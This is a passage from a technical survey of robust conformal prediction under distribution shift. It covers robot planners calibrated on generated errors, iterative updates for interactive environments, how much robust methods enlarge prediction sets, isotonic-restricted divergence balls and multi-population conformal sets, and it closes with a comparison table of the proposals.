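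The proofs require the bound only for the scores, so one can assume it for the scores alone. This condition is much weaker, but the guarantee then holds only for one predictor, one specification and one prediction time, while a bound on trajectories holds for all of them. A bound on trajectories can also come from knowledge of the system, such as how far the boxes may be from their usual place. Measuring the shift in the scores requires runs of the deployed system, and a user could calibrate directly on those runs.

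Zhao and colleagues say in both papers that their estimates are meant for validating the algorithms. In practice, they regard the radius as a tuning parameter, as is common in robust control.

### A planner with generated calibration data

Unlike a monitor, which only predicts what will happen, a planner also has to choose what the robot does next. In *When Environments Shift*, a robot drives among moving obstacles using model predictive control. At each time step, it plans a short sequence of moves and carries out only the first. It draws a disc around each predicted obstacle position, as in the driving experiment described earlier, and accepts only plans that are safe for every obstacle position inside the discs.

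To compute the score, each prediction error is divided by its typical size, and the largest result is taken over all obstacles, planning times and future time steps. Each disc's radius is its typical error multiplied by the same threshold, so a typical error of 0.5 m and a threshold of 1.2 give a radius of 0.6 m. With probability at least 90%, all obstacles stay inside their discs for the whole run.

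A large correction for the shift would make the discs so big that the robot could hardly move. The researchers therefore try to reduce the shift before correcting for it. They assume the robot can observe a quantity that describes its surroundings, such as traffic density, and that the distribution of prediction errors depends on this quantity.

One method trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate prediction errors for any value of the observed quantity. The robot then calibrates on errors generated for its current surroundings, so the divergence ball has to cover only the difference between the generated and real errors, not everything that has changed since the original data were collected. Generating more samples reduces the sampling error in the threshold but does not make the model more accurate.

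The planner adds the correction to the ordinary threshold. For both f-divergence and Lévy–Prokhorov balls, the correction is the worst-case quantile minus the ordinary one. It changes only the size of the discs in the planning problem. The experiments use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, so the correction equals the ball's radius. In the example above, a ball radius of 0.1 enlarges the disc from 0.6 to 0.65 m.

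The safety theorem also requires that the planner find an acceptable plan at every time step. Larger discs make this harder, and if none exists at some step, the theorem gives no guarantee for that run.

#### Ten simulated corridors

The researchers tested the planner in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents that avoid each other. The robot drove along a two-lane corridor with an oncoming obstacle in each lane. Ten test environments had slightly faster obstacles than the original environment, and goals progressively further to the side. Five of these environments supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five were new to it. The observed quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period.

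The target was 90%. The researchers compared four thresholds:

- The ordinary threshold from a single, fixed environment led to frequent collisions when the robot planned once and did not replan.
- The threshold from generated errors without a correction also led to some collisions in that setting.
- Adding a radius estimated from test data gave near-perfect safety and the target coverage in all ten environments.
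- Adding a radius calculated from a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's error did equally well.

Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was too low. Obstacles caused collisions only when they moved far outside their discs, so the robot can avoid collisions much more often than the discs cover the obstacles. The paper describes the robust discs as not overly conservative, but it compares only coverage and collisions, not how much the discs lengthened the robot's route.

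Both ways of choosing the radius need data from the test environment. The first compares real and generated scores. The second measures how well the diffusion model predicts noise on a small sample of real errors, and converts this into a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance. Such a bound is generally not enough for a correction based on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, because it limits only the root-mean-square movement of the scores. A tenth of the scores could each rise by about three times the radius. For environments without any data, the researchers suggest pooling data from the most similar known environments, which assumes that the errors change smoothly between environments.

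Generating 500 to 1000 scores and planning took less than half a second per step, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone. The researchers consider the combined time fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation advances in steps of 0.125 seconds, so a computation of nearly half a second would not finish before the next step.

All the test environments were simulated, as were those for the aircraft, the arm and the drones, so none of these experiments includes the move from a simulator to a physical machine.

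### When the plan changes the behaviour it predicts

Pedestrians react to cars, so calibration data from a slow car show how pedestrians behave around a slow car. If the resulting discs are small, the planner may drive faster, and pedestrians may then hesitate or run. New data collected at the higher speed would give larger discs, the car would slow down, and the pedestrians would change their behaviour again. *When Environments Shift* leaves this problem to future work.

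The monitors have a similar problem if anyone acts on their warnings. Calibration data from flights without intervention don't show what happens when the pilot pulls up after a warning.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the planning problem by changing the plan gradually. The robot starts with a disc radius known to be safe. It runs the resulting plan many times and records how far pedestrians deviate from their predicted paths. It then uses these data to choose the next radius, adding an allowance for how much the new plan could change the pedestrians' behaviour.

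For example, suppose the first radius is 2 m, the data show that 1 m would have been enough, and each pedestrian's deviation changes by at most as much as the radius does. Cutting the radius to 1.5 m is safe, because deviations can then grow to at most 1.5 m, but cutting it straight to 1 m is not, because they could grow to 2 m. If new data again show that 1 m is enough, the next radius can be 1.25 m.

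The allowance is the change in the planned controls multiplied by a constant. It acts like the radius of an ∞-Wasserstein ball, but it follows from a limit on how strongly people can react. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that such a constant exists if the robot's and the pedestrians' movements satisfy Lipschitz conditions. They also derive conditions under which the radius and the plan converge. They report that the method stayed safe and converged in tests with a quadcopter and with a car and a pedestrian.

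The Lipschitz constants are hard to determine for people, whose behaviour the method otherwise treats as unknown. The allowance can also become very large over long plans. If a difference in position grows by 10% at each step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps.

Some reactions are abrupt. A pedestrian may cross in front of a car but wait if the car is going slightly faster, so no Lipschitz constant bounds the change in the pedestrian's path. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball could allow for a few such decisions. If a new plan changes the decisions of at most 2% of pedestrians, raising the quantile level by 0.02 is enough to cover them, but the 2% bound still needs to be justified.

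The method also requires many runs of each plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the calibration-conditional guarantee with Hoeffding's inequality, which needs at least 150 runs per plan for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence applies to each plan separately. To have 95% confidence in a whole sequence of 20 plans, one can allow each plan's guarantee a 0.25% chance of failing. With 1000 runs per plan, this raises the quantile level from 0.939 to 0.955. The robot must also follow each plan without adjusting it, so it cannot use the replanning that prevented many of the collisions in the corridor.

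## What the methods cost in set size, and when the sets become trivial

The radius determines how far a robust method raises the quantile level, or how much it adds to the threshold. How much the sets grow also depends on how heavy the upper tail of the scores is, which the choice of ball does not affect.

### From a higher level to a wider interval

For a 90% target, a chi-square radius of 0.111 raises the level from 0.90 to 0.963. The interval may then miss only 3.7% of the calibration distribution instead of 10%, so the miss rate must fall by a factor of 2.7. If the errors are Gaussian, the interval must be 27% wider. Laplace errors have an exponential tail and require an interval 43% wider. Cauchy errors have a tail so heavy that the miss rate falls only in proportion to one over the width, so the interval must be about 2.7 times as wide, or 170% wider.

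Adding a fixed amount to the threshold widens the interval by the same amount whatever the tail. The table compares raising the level with two other corrections, all sized to widen the interval by 27% for Gaussian errors. One is a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0 and ε equal to 27% of the ordinary interval's half-width. The other is a 1-Wasserstein ball with a radius just under 1% of that half-width.

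| Errors | Level raised to 0.963 | Fixed amount ε added | 1-Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7% wider | 27% wider | 15% wider |
| Gaussian | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Laplace | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| Cauchy | about 170% | 27% | about 50% |

Kullback–Leibler and total-variation balls that give the level 0.963 enlarge the sets by the same amount as the chi-square ball. The increase in set size from the Wasserstein ball grows with tail weight, but much more slowly than the increase from a higher level. With a heavy tail, more of the largest scores already lie above the new threshold, and the allowed movement can push the rest farther.

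Real errors can be close to Gaussian in the range that matters. In Long and colleagues' driving experiment, raising coverage from 90.1% to 93.4% increased the disc's radius by 12%, from 24.0 to 26.8 m. Gaussian errors would have increased it by 11%.

The same rise in coverage made the average set 50% larger on ImageNet and 16% larger on the exam questions. For a classifier, the increase depends on how many wrong labels have scores between the old threshold and the new one. The calibration scores can't be used to count these labels, because they belong only to true labels. A user can measure the increase before deployment by building both sets on unlabelled inputs and counting the classes in each.

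### When no calibration score ranks high enough

The largest of n calibration scores can serve as the threshold for levels up to n/(n+1). At any higher level, the set is trivial. For a 90% target, this happens above the following radii:

| Ball | Marginal, n = 100 | Marginal, n = 1000 | 95% confidence, n = 100 | 95% confidence, n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.097 |
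| Kullback–Leibler (nats) | 0.145 | 0.367 | 0.054 | 0.259 |
| Chi-square | 0.83 | 9.8 | 0.17 | 3.2 |

The last two columns are for calibration-conditional coverage and follow from a lower bound that Cauchois and colleagues prove for the coverage of a single calibration set. With 100 examples, this stricter guarantee cuts the largest usable chi-square radius to about a fifth.

More data help a great deal with chi-square, somewhat with Kullback–Leibler and hardly at all with total variation. At n = 1000, the set built from the largest score misses about 0.1% of the calibration distribution, so a shift has to make misses 100 times as common to lower coverage to 90%. Chi-square depends on the square of this ratio, so it is very large for such a shift. Kullback–Leibler depends on the ratio's logarithm. Total variation measures only how much probability moves, which is 0.099 here and can't exceed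 0.1 for this drop in coverage, however large n is.

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies the chi-square limit by about ten and adds about 0.23 nats to the Kullback–Leibler limit, while the limit for total variation stays below α. The theory in the 2020 version of *Robust Validation* assumes that f(t)/t grows without bound as t grows. This assumption excludes total variation and ensures that every finite radius gives a level below 1, so the threshold is always finite with enough calibration data.

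Lévy–Prokhorov balls have the same limits on ρ as total variation balls. The finite-sample correction of Aolaritei and colleagues lowers these limits slightly, to 0.080 for n = 100 and 0.098 for n = 1000.

For f(t) = (t − 1)², Cauchois and colleagues print a closed formula connecting the radius to the level, but it contains an extra factor of 2 and is correct only for ½(t − 1)². The constant is therefore worth checking in any code that computes chi-square limits. A program that uses the formula as printed returns trivial sets once the radius reaches 0.41 at n = 100, or 4.9 at n = 1000. Its sets keep their coverage guarantee but are larger than necessary.

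These limits explain some of the joint ball's infinite intervals in Ai and Ren's main simulation. With 1000 calibration examples, the limit is 0.367 nats, and the two larger input shifts are 0.25 and 0.64 nats. At the 0.64 shift, an accurate estimate of the radius exceeds the limit, so it had to give the trivial set.

The airfoil tilt is similar, with a median chi-square divergence of 3.65. Protecting a 95% set against every shift of that size takes about 1500 calibration examples. The dataset has 1503 rows, and only a third of them were used for calibration.

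Sets become much wider well before they become trivial. Just below the limit, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and with Laplace errors the interval is on average 2.3 times as wide as the ordinary conformal interval for n = 100 and 3.3 times as wide for n = 1000. The larger sample gives the wider interval because it allows a much larger radius.

### Finite thresholds that admit every class

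A 1-Wasserstein ball never makes the threshold infinite, because it limits how far the largest tenth of the scores can move on average.

The set can still be trivial if the score is one minus the probability of a class, since a threshold of 1 then admits every class. The worst-case quantile reaches 1 when the radius r is a tenth of the average distance between 1 and the largest tenth of the scores. If that tenth averages 0.98, a radius of 0.002 makes the set trivial, however many calibration examples there are.

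The negative log-probability has no maximum, so a method can add more to the threshold before the sets become trivial. A threshold of t admits at most e^t classes, so a set cannot contain all 1000 ImageNet classes until t reaches 6.9. If the largest tenth of the scores averages 4, reaching that threshold requires a radius of at least 0.29. The two scores rank the classes in the same order and give identical ordinary conformal sets, so the choice between them matters only when a method adds to the threshold.

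### The worst shift follows the model's errors

All these increases in set size come from guarding against the most harmful distribution in the ball. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) prove in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* that for a broad class of balls, including all f-divergence balls, the worst-case likelihood ratio never decreases as the model's expected loss increases. The worst shift therefore puts the most extra weight on the examples where the model does worst.

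When the loss is a miss, the ratio takes only two values. At level 0.963 with a 90% target, every missed example becomes 2.7 times as common and every covered example 0.93 times as common. All misses get the same ratio, whether they come from an unusual house, a typing error or bad luck.

Few real shifts are the worst case for their size. Suppose a tenth of houses are old, and a 90% interval misses 19% of old houses and 9% of the others. If the share of old houses doubles, the chi-square divergence is 0.111 and the miss rate rises from 10% to 11%. The worst shift with the same divergence raises it to 20%. A chi-square ball of radius 0.111 contains both shifts, so the intervals must be wide enough to protect against the second even if only the first is plausible.

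The objection is therefore that worst-case protection is often wasteful. The airfoil tilts, for example, were far from the worst case. But the change in the drones' speed came close to it, and a user who knows nothing about the shift's direction cannot rule out the worst case.

### Restricting the likelihood ratio

Gui and colleagues shrink the ball using unlabelled inputs from the test population. Like Ai and Ren, they use a classifier to estimate the likelihood ratio, w₀(x), but they rely only on its ranking of the inputs, not its values. The true ratio may be any nondecreasing function of w₀, as long as the test input distribution stays within a Kullback–Leibler ball. They assume that the distribution of labels given inputs does not change.

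The calculation sorts the calibration examples by w₀ and records which ones the prediction set misses. It then fits a nondecreasing curve to these hits and misses by isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values wherever they would otherwise fall. Gui and colleagues prove that the worst case over the restricted ball equals the ordinary worst case with this curve in place of the original losses. For a single ordering like this one, the fit takes time proportional to n after sorting.

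For instance, if four equal groups of examples, in order of w₀, have miss rates of 6%, 12%, 8% and 14%, the fitted curve is 6%, 10%, 10% and 14%. A chi-square ball of radius 0.111 can then raise the overall miss rate from 10% to at most 10.9%, whereas the unrestricted ball can raise it to 20%. If the miss rate fell as w₀ rose, the fitted curve would be flat, and no correction would be needed because the test population would contain more of the easy inputs.

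Most of this gain comes from assuming that the labels do not shift. If the user knew the four miss rates exactly and allowed any change in the groups' sizes within the ball, the worst case would be almost as low, at 11.1%. The ordering is useful mainly because nobody observes the probability of a miss at a single input. If every input has a 10% chance of a miss, no shift in the inputs can change coverage, but a calculation based on the recorded misses puts extra weight on them and gives a loss that cannot occur. Gui and colleagues construct a case in which the true loss is zero but the estimated loss stays above a positive constant however large the sample. Averaging along the ordering removes this error as n grows.

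#### White wine and red wine

In their real-data test, they predicted quality ratings of Portuguese wines from physical and chemical measurements. They calibrated on white wines and tested on red wines, with a 90% target. They fitted w₀ on only 50 wines of each colour and used 1900 white wines to estimate the worst case.

Ordinary and weighted intervals both fell short of the 90% coverage target. The restricted ball reached it without excessively wide intervals, while the plain Kullback–Leibler ball covered far too much and gave extremely wide ones. Gui and colleagues set the radius for this comparison to an estimate of the divergence between the two groups, and they also tried radii from 0.02 to 2 nats. The plain ball's coverage approached 100% before the radius reached 0.1 nats, whereas the restricted ball was much less sensitive to the radius.

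Part of the plain ball's increase in set size comes from how they turned the worst case into a threshold. They computed how much a shift could raise the miss rate of an ordinary 90% set and subtracted that increase from the allowed 10%. At 0.044 nats, the miss rate can double to 20%, which leaves an allowance of zero, so the interval has to cover everything. The exact inflated level at that radius is only 0.966. The plain ball would still give a finite threshold at 0.4 nats if they used the exact level with a 90% target and 1900 examples.

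In their simulations with 20 inputs, no conversion would have given the plain ball a finite threshold. When the two populations differed only in their means, the divergence between the inputs was 2 nats, and a finite threshold at that radius requires more than 12 billion calibration examples. The restricted ball, given the same true radius, had coverage very close to 90%. When logistic regression could not represent the true ratio, the restricted ball's coverage was slightly above 90%, and its intervals were about as wide as weighted intervals that used the true ratio.

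The restricted method has a weaker guarantee than the f-divergence methods. Its estimate of the worst case becomes accurate as n grows, but the paper does not prove finite-sample coverage for the resulting intervals. The user also has to believe that the ordering holds and that the distribution of labels for given features does not shift. Gui and colleagues bound the error when the ordering is only approximately right. If red wines received systematically different ratings from white wines with the same measurements, the restricted ball would not contain that change at any radius.

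### Several observed populations instead of a ball

A hospital network may have labelled data from each of its hospitals but not know which kind of patient will come next. For cases like this, Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the ball with a list of populations, here one per hospital. They calibrate a prediction set on each population and take the union of the sets.

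Max-p aggregation computes a p-value for each label in each population, roughly the share of that population's calibration scores at least as large as the label's own. It includes a label in the final set if the label's largest p-value over all the populations is at least α. This set is the union of the sets calibrated on each population, so it contains the set calibrated on the population that the test example comes from. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for each population and for every mixture of them, without the need to choose a radius.

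Groups A and B from earlier show how much this can shrink the sets. B makes up a tenth of the calibration data, and its scores are all higher than A's. To protect against every mixture of A and B, including B alone, the threshold has to cover 90% of B, which corresponds to the level 0.99. The distance from the calibration distribution to B alone is 9 in chi-square, 2.3 nats in Kullback–Leibler divergence and 0.9 in total variation. A chi-square ball of radius 9 needs the level 0.9989, and with 1000 examples the Kullback–Leibler and total variation balls, with radii 2.3 and 0.9, give trivial sets.

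If all populations share one score, their sets are nested, and the union is the set with the highest threshold. Xu and colleagues used this set as their worst-case baseline. If each population has its own model, the sets can differ in shape, and the union can be much larger than any of them.

#### Making the union smaller

Yang and Jin reduce the union by learning a better score. Suppose one input has four possible classes with these probabilities in two hospitals:

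| Class | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 85% | 85% |
| b | 6% | 5% |
| c | 5% | 6% |
| d | 4% | 4% |

Taking the most probable classes until their probabilities add up to at least 90% gives {a, b} in hospital 1 and {a, c} in hospital 2, so the union has three classes. But {a, b} alone has 91% coverage in hospital 1 and 90% in hospital 2.

They prove that, apart from ties, the smallest set with the required coverage in every population consists of the labels for which a weighted sum of the populations' probabilities exceeds 1. The weights depend on the input, and a population has a positive weight only where its coverage requirement is binding. The algorithm estimates the probabilities and weights from training data, uses the negative of the weighted sum as the score for every population, and applies max-p aggregation. Errors in these estimates can make the sets larger but do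 not affect the coverage guarantee.

In simulations with three populations, six classes and a 90% target, the learned score made the sets 34.39% smaller on average than the simple union. In regression, the intervals were about 22% narrower. Sets calibrated on a single population fell far short of the target coverage on the others. In classification, the learned sets were nearly as small as those computed from the true probabilities. The gap was larger in regression, where the method has to estimate a continuous density. Each population had 2000 examples, and Yang and Jin averaged the results over 100 runs.

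They also tested it on satellite images in 62 classes from six world regions, on wealth estimates for urban and rural areas, and on the use of medical services by white and non-white patients. On the wealth data, calibrating on one kind of area gave coverage as low as about 60% on the other. On all three datasets, the learned sets came close to 90% coverage in the worst population and were smaller than the simple union. On the satellite images, they were even smaller than some of the single-region sets.

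These reductions in set size are relative to the simple union. Yang and Jin do not compare their sets with those from an f-divergence or Wasserstein ball, so the 34% does not measure how set size would change if a user switched from a ball to their method. The learned regression sets can also consist of several separate intervals, which may be awkward to act on.

Each additional population makes the union larger on average, even if it is identical to the others, because the union uses the highest of their noisy thresholds. With six identical populations and 250 calibration examples in each, a 90% target gives about 92.4% coverage. At the same target, a population with fewer than nine calibration examples makes the whole union trivial.

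The guarantee covers only the listed populations and their mixtures. It does not cover a new hospital whose patient distribution differs even slightly from every such mixture, whereas a ball allows for small differences of every kind. Putting a small ball around each population and taking the union of the robust sets would cover both cases, but would raise the threshold for each population.

### The proposals side by side

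Each guarantee in the table holds only if the true shift is one of those in the second column. The last column describes how the researchers set the radius, or its closest equivalent, in their experiments.

| Proposal | Shifts allowed | What the user must know | Correction | Guarantee | Radius in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchois and colleagues | f-divergence ball around the scores | ρ, or the smallest share of the data to protect | Higher level | Marginal | Fixed at 0.01 on UCI data; learned from calibration data on images; taken from the previous week's change for COVID-19 |
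| Ai and Ren | Any change in inputs with a finite likelihood ratio; f-divergence ball for labels given inputs | Unlabelled test inputs and ρ | Weighted scores and a higher level | Marginal, minus a loss from errors in the weights | Known shift in simulations; a range of values on real data |
| Aolaritei and colleagues | All examples move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ by any amount | ε in score units, and ρ | Higher level plus ε | Marginal | ρ known and ε based on test coverage for artificial shifts; both read off test data for wildlife cameras |
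| Long and colleagues | Same as Aolaritei and colleagues | ε and ρ, plus a density bound for the DRO version | Same, plus a margin for sampling error | Calibration-conditional | Tuned on corrupted images; set by hand for driving |
| Iutzeler and Mazoyer | 2-Wasserstein ball | r, including an allowance for sampling error | Smallest width with an acceptable worst-case loss | Calibration-conditional | Tuned |
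| Xu and colleagues | Mixtures of known sources | Labelled data from each source and unlabelled test inputs | Retrained model and weighted scores | Bound on the coverage gap | No radius; training penalty tuned by dataset and target |
| Zhao and colleagues | f-divergence ball around trajectories | ρ | Higher level | Marginal | Estimated from runs in the test environment |
| *When Environments Shift* | ∞-Wasserstein ball around generated prediction errors | r and an observable description of the environment | Fixed amount added | Coverage over a whole run | Estimated from test data, or calculated from a bound that also uses them |
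| Gui and colleagues | Change in inputs only, in a known order and within a Kullback–Leibler ball | Unlabelled test inputs and ρ | Higher level | Approximate, for large samples | True value in simulations; estimated for wine; also varied over a range |
| Yang and Jin | Mixtures of observed populations | Labelled data from each population | Union of sets | Marginal, for every population | No radius |
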